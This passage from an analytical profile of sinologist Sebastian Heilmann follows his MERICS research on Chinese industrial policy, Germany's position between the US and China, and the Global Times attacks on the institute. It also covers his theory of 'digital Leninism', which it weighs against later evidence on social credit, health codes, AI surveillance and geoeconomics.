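Wübbeke and colleagues predicted that the plan would create a small vanguard of very competitive firms but probably fail to modernise Chinese industry as a whole. Local governments were overspending in campaign-style drives, officials were fixated on numerical targets, and little initiative came from below. The last point applies Heilmann's argument about top-level design to manufacturing. The team recommended that Europe screen state-backed takeovers of high-tech firms, check whether China's targets broke trade law, and start a small industrial policy of its own for cyber defence.

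Chinese officials, however, said that rich economies were hostile because the plan would turn China from a cheap supplier into a direct competitor, according to ISDP's *Made in China 2025*. This explanation has some merit, since every late industrialiser has tried to make the same change. Wübbeke and colleagues saw nothing wrong with Chinese firms buying technology abroad, but they objected to the state financing and steering some of the purchases while keeping foreign firms out of markets in China.

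The plan soon embarrassed Beijing. After Heilmann left, Zenglein and Holzmann reported in *Evolving Made in China 2025* that Beijing had dropped the name from official rhetoric but continued the policy, and that the plan had led foreign governments and companies to see China more as a rival than a partner.

### Germany between Washington and Beijing

In April 2018 Heilmann wrote *Germany's export industry in a US-China squeeze* with Guntram Wolff, then director of Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels. MERICS published the full text on its website, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran a short version. Donald Trump was threatening tariffs on German cars, and China was trying to replace German carmakers, engineering firms and chemical companies. Germany had an external surplus of almost 8 per cent of GDP and depended on both markets.

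They first proposed changes within Germany. Berlin should let companies write off investment faster and spend more on roads, broadband and schools, so that more growth came from German demand. Europe should support young digital industries and, if necessary, its own makers of 5G equipment. It should also screen foreign investments and protect strategic technologies from state-backed buyers.

Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, had been less worried in late 2015. Its *Reform oder Instabilität* (2015) called the economy's vulnerability to a Chinese slowdown "still moderate", since only a very few companies did a large share of their business in China, and described restricted market access as a bigger problem. The two views are partly compatible, because the federation was considering the risk that China would buy less, while Heilmann and Wolff also feared that China would make the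 same goods itself.

Both have since happened. In *European exports in geopolitical storms*, Poitiers, Barata da Rocha and Boivin (2025) find that demand growth from the United States and China is weakening structurally. The Centre for European Reform (CER, 2026) reports that China's trade surplus with the EU is growing by around 30 per cent a year, and warns of deindustrialisation in Germany. The 2018 diagnosis was good, and the 2016 study correctly put Germany among the most exposed. Weak demand inside China also pushes goods abroad, so the growing surplus does not prove that all of Chinese industry has caught up.

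A month later Heilmann wrote *Germany needs China to save the global order from Trump's attacks*, an article that is harder to reconcile with his reputation as a critic of Beijing. As Angela Merkel set off on her eleventh visit to China as chancellor, he advised her to work with Xi to save the World Trade Organization and the Iran nuclear deal. He also wanted faster talks on an EU-China investment agreement. He knew that China preached open markets while keeping its own half closed, and he wanted Merkel to test whether Beijing meant what it said. Germany and China went on to praise free trade together but did little jointly against Washington, on which Germany relied for its security.

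Heilmann reasoned that German companies and diplomats could spread their activities more widely but could not detach themselves from China. He calls this a "gravitational dilemma" in *Niche Diplomacy at Work*.

### The Global Times attack and Heilmann's departure

The *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, had been attacking MERICS since March 2017. Its best-known attack was a February 2018 opinion piece called "Misguided Academics Promote China-EU Confrontation". The piece responded to a report that MERICS and the Global Public Policy Institute, another Berlin think tank, had published on Chinese political influence in Europe. The report urged EU states to act together, pay for independent expertise on China and offer alternatives to Chinese investment, according to China Digital Times.

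The China Media Project (2018), which studies Chinese media, translated a longer *Global Times* article from the week before. The article claimed that about 80 per cent of MERICS articles had been negative before the newspaper's exposé of March 2017 and about 50 per cent afterwards, but did not explain how they had been counted. It quoted an unnamed China expert in Hamburg who dismissed the institute's output as "China research for the entertainment section", with no serious argument or sense of history. It also cited a report in the Berlin daily *Der Tagesspiegel* that older German think tanks feared a MERICS monopoly on China expertise.

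Anonymous quotations in a party newspaper are poor evidence of what German scholars thought. Still, the complaints about history and monopoly are not absurd. MERICS published weekly comment on current events, and no university department could match its budget for press work. But the complaint about history is an odd one to make against Heilmann, who had traced Chinese policy-making back to 1928. The newspaper reported that MERICS refused it interviews because the institute did not speak to state media. That November, Michael Schwarz, managing director of Stiftung Mercator, gave something like an answer when he said that factual and independent analysis mattered all the more because China increasingly acted as a competitor and partly as an opponent.

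Heilmann had left by then. In January 2018 Stiftung Mercator and the institute announced that he would return to his Trier chair on 1 September. The foundation cited "familial reasons" without elaborating. The *Global Times* suggested that the foundation had lost confidence in him and noted that he was leaving before the first five-year funding period ended. However, he left only about four months early, and the newspaper's sources were again mostly anonymous. The foundation praised his work, kept him closely associated with the institute and continued to fund it. Its contribution for the second five years was smaller, about 14.6 million euros, but it had said that it wanted MERICS to find other funders as well.

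A selection committee chose Frank Pieke, a professor of contemporary Chinese studies at Leiden, as director from 1 August, with Huotari as his deputy. The choice became public in May. Stiftung Mercator (2018) presented the pair as a mix of advancement and continuity. Pieke wanted to give the institute a more European profile.

### MERICS after Heilmann

MERICS opened a Brussels office in 2019, and Huotari later became its executive director. In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Beijing retaliated by sanctioning several European politicians, scholars and organisations, including MERICS. MERICS researchers then had far less access to China. China lifted the sanctions at least in part in July 2025, when Huotari was able to travel there again.

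The sanctions did the institute no harm in Berlin. In November 2023 the Bundestag's budget committee granted it a permanent 500,000 euros a year from 2024, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Deutschland stärkt seine China-Kompetenz* (2023), about a fifth of what the foundation had promised for each of the following five years. German ministries, other European governments and companies also pay for projects, so MERICS depends less on a single owner's goodwill than it did under Heilmann and more on the governments and firms it advises.

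## Digital Leninism and his work since returning to Trier

In 2015 Heilmann feared that Xi's centralisation would end the local initiative that had made China adaptable. By 2017, while still at MERICS, he was arguing that technology had begun to make central control far more effective. He called the result "digital Leninism", meaning Leninist party rule strengthened by digital surveillance, data analysis and AI.

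The earliest dated use of the term appears to be in the description of a talk he gave at Harvard. USC US-China Institute's *Leninism Upgraded* (2017) dates the talk to 22 March 2017, and ChinaSource's *Digital Leninism* quotes the description, which is mostly about regulation. As payments and communication moved online, Chinese regulators wanted to compile a "social credit" score for every market participant, which would give them regularly updated profiles of all companies and citizens.

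Others were using similar phrases. *Drastically intensified internet censorship. New type of propaganda. IT-backed authoritarianism* (2016), a paper from his own institute, MERICS, found that China's new cyberspace regulator cared more about controlling information than about stopping hackers. Creemers (2017) wrote about the political culture of the Chinese internet in *Cyber-Leninism*. But journalists credited Heilmann with "digital Leninism", and the term spread after MERICS published his essay on big data and governance. *Digital authoritarianism/Leninism* (Mag 2017), a post to a mailing list on Chinese culture, dates the essay to 2 October 2017. Its opening lines, reprinted in the blog post *Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance* (Mike Norman Economics 2017), call China's course a major challenge to liberal market economies and democracies.

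In January 2018 Heilmann emphasized the monitoring of individuals. Leng quotes him in *In China, big data is watching you*, a South China Morning Post report, as saying that social credit went beyond anything in Orwell because it was "a daily update, something that constantly moves with you". His theory had chiefly concerned regulation in March 2017, but it now also described how the party would watch each citizen, and this second version is much easier to test.

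### From data to obedience

The system Heilmann describes begins with data collection. Police, courts and other agencies keep records on people and firms. Cameras in public places identify passers-by, and smartphones constantly supply data on where their owners go, whom they contact and what they buy. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent hold much of this data and, according to Heilmann, must pass it to the state without limit. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes a legal basis for some of that access, the 2016 cybersecurity law, which requires internet companies to step up surveillance of their networks.

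Software then searches the data for patterns and for people or firms that depart from them. The state attaches consequences to the results. A good record makes it easier to get a loan, and a bad one can keep a person off planes and trains. Companies and government offices also have records, so the party can use the same method on its own officials.

For the last step, Heilmann borrows Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a design that lets one overseer watch many people. They cannot tell whether he is looking at any given moment, so they have to behave as if he always is. Older states could not build one because their organisations were too clumsy and had too many blind spots. Heilmann thinks Beijing wants people to absorb its rules so completely that they stop noticing the control. Neighbours and business partners would shun anyone who lost their trustworthy status, and the state would need almost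 no police.

This step could work even if the technology did not, as long as people believed that it did. But they would also have to know which behaviour counts against them, which requires officials to apply clear rules the same way everywhere. Heilmann's own research on Chinese local government gives little reason to expect that officials would do so.

### Could data repair central planning?

The other half of the argument is economic. Central planners used to set crude targets because they lacked good information. Browne (2017), writing in the Wall Street Journal, recalls a Soviet quota for chandeliers measured in tons, which produced chandeliers too heavy to hang. He uses Heilmann's term to describe Xi's hope of avoiding such errors. Sensors would report how factory machines performed against industrial goals, regulators would follow credit and investment in real time, and algorithms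 would help them prevent speculative bubbles. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said in 2016 that the planned economy would get "bigger and bigger" over the next 30 years.

Some Chinese economists shared the hope. The Elcano Royal Institute's *100 years after the Russian Revolution* summarises a proposal by Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li for an economy "based on the market and led by planning". They were answering Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. They wrote that big data could find that knowledge, shorten the delay between drawing up a plan and carrying it out, and match mass production to individual tastes. The institute also reports John Thornhill's doubts in the Financial Times that collecting data is much easier than using it sensibly, and that an economy run this way may not innovate.

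In May 2018, in an article republished as MERICS's *Facing up to China's state-led tech revolution*, Heilmann wrote that centralised data collection "may turn out to have a systemic advantage" over democracies with their privacy and competition rules. He noted that many China watchers had expected Xi's tightening to stifle innovation, and that so far it had not. He had been close to that view himself in 2015. His later position on innovation was the better one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, although the company had grown out of a hedge fund rather than a state plan.

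The case for better planning is weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from the stock-market regulator that Heilmann had studied in 2001. The CSRC supervised badly in the 1990s mainly because the leadership gave it conflicting tasks, which more data would not have fixed. According to Laskai's *China's Big Data Push Runs Into Orwell and Red Tape*, the regulator commissioned a unified data system in 2014 to catch insider trading, but its own departments resisted. Xiao Gang, then its chairman, complained that some of them were "self-centered" and made up excuses to avoid connecting their systems. Departments have good reason to resist, since data that nobody else holds gives them influence. Industry can resist too. In February 2016 the national drug regulator gave up a scheme to track medicines on an Alibaba platform after pharmaceutical companies protested.

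Markets for data have done little better. Guiyang opened the first big data exchange in 2015 and more than 30 others followed, but according to MERICS's *China activates data in the national interest*, they "failed to meet expectations" because businesses lacked incentives. In April 2022 the party and government leadership called for a single national data market instead. Real-time information also did not prevent a property bubble. Chinese developers' enormous debts were publicly visible as they grew, and Beijing's limits on their borrowing in 2020 helped set off a slump that lasted for years.

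### The Dangers of Herd Life

Heilmann's fullest statement on AI is *The Dangers of Herd Life*, an essay in eight theses published in Berlin Policy Journal. It very likely appeared between late 2018 and autumn 2020. The essay calls Jack Ma a model member of the Communist Party, a membership that became widely known only in November 2018. It also presents him as a loyal idol, an unlikely description after he publicly attacked China's financial regulators in October 2020.

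Heilmann argues in the essay that China and the West are competing over rival views of human nature. In the European Enlightenment view, people are individuals who can think and decide for themselves. Heilmann thinks social media, games and targeted advertising have shown how easily people can be led, and he blames American platforms for this as well as Chinese ones. In his account, the Chinese party never shared the Enlightenment view and sees people as a herd, with the party leader as chief herdsman, companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as "junior herdsmen", and the security and internet authorities as dogs. The companies may search widely for new markets as long as they never question the hierarchy.

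Heilmann expected the dogs to "bite quickly and hard", and the case of Ma bears this out. Days after Ma's speech, regulators stopped the stock-market launch of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Ma largely disappeared from public view. But Heilmann had used Ma as his example of a businessman who would not need such treatment. *Disrupting the Chinese state*, a paper by Creemers, similarly describes a growing symbiosis between the big internet companies and the party-state. Both accounts made such an open conflict between the two sides seem unlikely.

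In his fifth thesis, Heilmann calls AI "a perfect instrument in the hands of a communist party". He reasons that AI can analyse huge quantities of data centrally and find the rules that work best for the largest number of people. It can therefore overcome the "chaotic, self-seeking individual pursuit of happiness", as communist revolutionaries had wanted to do since the early twentieth century. He cites the investor Peter Thiel, who called AI "communist".

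He also predicts that, after a period of testing, AI will be able to do this work "without the deficient human organization of a communist party". In his view, China could then install its social order in a country without such a party, and AI would achieve a planned society free of conflict more effectively than any party-state had.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. For two decades he had explained China's success by things a party does, such as appointing officials and choosing among local trials. Software might do part of this, but someone still has to choose what it should optimise, and data cannot settle people's disagreements about that. The prediction cannot be called wrong, because it is open-ended and no country has yet tried anything like it, but Heilmann gives little argument for it.

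Heilmann writes that at least 18 countries already used Chinese techniques for monitoring public spaces or online communication, and that Europeans badly underestimated the demand for Chinese "smart city" systems. Governments with fast-growing cities wanted help with traffic, energy and crime, and China offered complete packages. He allows that such systems might bring peace, prosperity and environmental sustainability.

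Governments did want the equipment, but buying cameras does not reproduce China's social order in another country. Belgrade, for example, installed Huawei cameras, but after public opposition the Serbian government twice withdrew draft laws that would have let the police use facial recognition.

For Europe he recommends a "purposive and consistent separation" from Chinese models of digital control, even if this brings economic and political disadvantages. He would begin with Huawei's role in 5G networks, then move on to Tencent's app WeChat and Alibaba's online trade. He also wants Europe to stop manipulative uses of data by American platforms and build competitive digital businesses of its own. In May 2018 he had still wanted faster talks on an investment agreement with China. The two positions are compatible, but the essay puts much more weight on the risks of being connected. Germany moved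 partly in this direction in 2024, when its government agreed with network operators to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

Heilmann calls the large technical systems behind digital Leninism "highly vulnerable" and doubts that Beijing can impose conformity without resistance. He writes that people will probably react only once surveillance reaches into every part of daily life and leaves them no escape. But he thinks it irresponsible to count on the system failing, because the party has so often surprised outsiders with its capacity to learn.

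### What became of social credit

Beijing launched the social credit plan in 2014 and meant to have the system in place by 2020, but it has never introduced a single national score for individuals, let alone a constantly updated one. Courts, ministries and cities instead run separate schemes that record whether people and companies keep to particular rules. The best known is the courts' blacklist of people who fail to obey a judgment, often by not paying a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities gave residents points, under schemes that differed a good deal.

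Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, warned in 2017 that foreign reports had conflated largely unrelated things, such as court blacklists and a private scoring scheme run by Alibaba's financial affiliate. Vincent Brussee of MERICS reached a similar view in 2022, describing the social credit system as fragmented, not very digital and aimed mostly at businesses.

The March 2017 description of digital Leninism, with its emphasis on business regulation, has therefore proved more accurate than the remarks of January 2018. Heilmann seems to have treated an ambitious central plan as a forecast, which is surprising because he had shown that Chinese policy rarely moves straight from plan to practice. Based on his model, he would have expected years of uneven local trials, many of them unsuccessful, which is roughly what happened.

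The health code used during the Covid-19 pandemic was the closest China came to a rating that moved with a person. From 2020 an app showed each user a green, yellow or red code, which determined whether they could enter a station, an office or a shop. *The Big Data Bureau*, a study drawing on interviews with 14 officials in four cities, credits the party's use of data with "remarkable results" against the disease. But in June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou also gave red codes to bank customers who were on their way to protest about frozen deposits. This was very close to the control Heilmann had described, although it caused an outcry and the authorities punished the officials responsible.

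In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the pandemic restrictions, and within weeks the government dropped most of them, including much of the code system. The protests fit Heilmann's expectation that people would react when control left them no escape. But the protesters were angrier about lockdowns than about data, and the economic damage and the spread of the virus also pushed Beijing to change course.

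### What AI has added

There is better evidence that AI helps the party prevent protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, finds that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that places that had done so later saw less protest than one would otherwise expect. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software. These results support Heilmann's views that AI is useful to an authoritarian government and that repression need not hold back innovation in this field. Yang is also the economist who counted China's policy trials with Shaoda Wang.

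They do not show that AI could replace the party. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends above all on organisation, with large numbers of informants and close cooperation between police and party bodies at every level. Technology adds to this but did not create it. If Pei is right, a foreign government that buys Chinese equipment does not get the organisation on which the system mainly depends. Heilmann's former co-author Elizabeth Perry discussed the book in a review essay, *China’s Governance in the “New Era” of Xi Jinping* (2024).

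Heilmann wrote his main texts on AI before chatbots became popular in late 2022, and he has made no comparably well-known statement about newer language models. These models could improve censorship by catching irony and allusion, which keyword filters miss. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 texts that somebody had prepared to train a language model to flag sensitive material. It included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which a list of banned words would miss. The leak shows what the makers wanted, but not how well the model worked or how widely anyone used it.

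Language models also give the censors more to do. They are trained on huge amounts of text, some of which the party would never have approved, and can produce an unwelcome answer to almost any question. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and officials check them before release. So far AI has needed more party supervision, the opposite of what the fifth thesis predicts for the long run.

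### Geoeconomics

Back at Trier, Heilmann has concentrated since 2019 on geoeconomics, the use of trade, finance, technology and supply chains as instruments of power between states. His argument about digital systems led him to this subject. If China and the West build incompatible networks, companies have to decide which to use, and governments can punish them for the choice. Management Circle's *Experte Prof. Dr. Sebastian Heilmann* quotes him on "two increasingly incompatible digital civilizations" that will shape markets, politics and the military in this century.

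His main publication from this period is *Geoeconomics: How Geopolitical Rivalries Reshape Global Markets* (2025), written with Bastian Dürr. According to Sinolytics' *Bastian Dürr*, Dürr had worked at Trier since 2020, advised European policymakers on disruptions to global markets and was completing a doctorate on the EU's dependence on imported critical raw materials. The two presented the book on 5 February 2026 in a webinar series on European trade policy, as Trier University's *Geoeconomics* (2026) announced. Its central claim, stated in the subtitle, is that rivalry between states is changing how markets work. In his MERICS years Heilmann had mostly asked what Chinese industrial policy would do to German exporters, while the newer work also deals with what Europe has to import. The subject became urgent in 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and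 arms manufacturers need for magnets, and some European car suppliers had to stop production.

His predictions about China's rise have also become bolder. In *Beschleunigter hegemonialer Übergang*, a short article from October 2025, Heilmann (2025) expects China to become the dominant world power by the end of this decade, which people had long thought possible only around mid-century. He attributes much of this to US policy. He argues that Joe Biden had some success in uniting the West against China, but that Donald Trump's "America First" policy was driving allies away. In *The Dangers of Herd Life*, Heilmann had looked much further ahead, to 2050, when he thought the Chinese economy might be twice the size of the American one.

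The new date is very early. At market exchange rates, China's economy was only about two-thirds the size of America's in 2025, and the dollar remained the world's main currency. China's hold over rare earths helped it win concessions from Trump that autumn, which shows that it can resist American pressure. But dominance would require other countries to follow China's lead, and many, including Germany, were trying to depend on it less.
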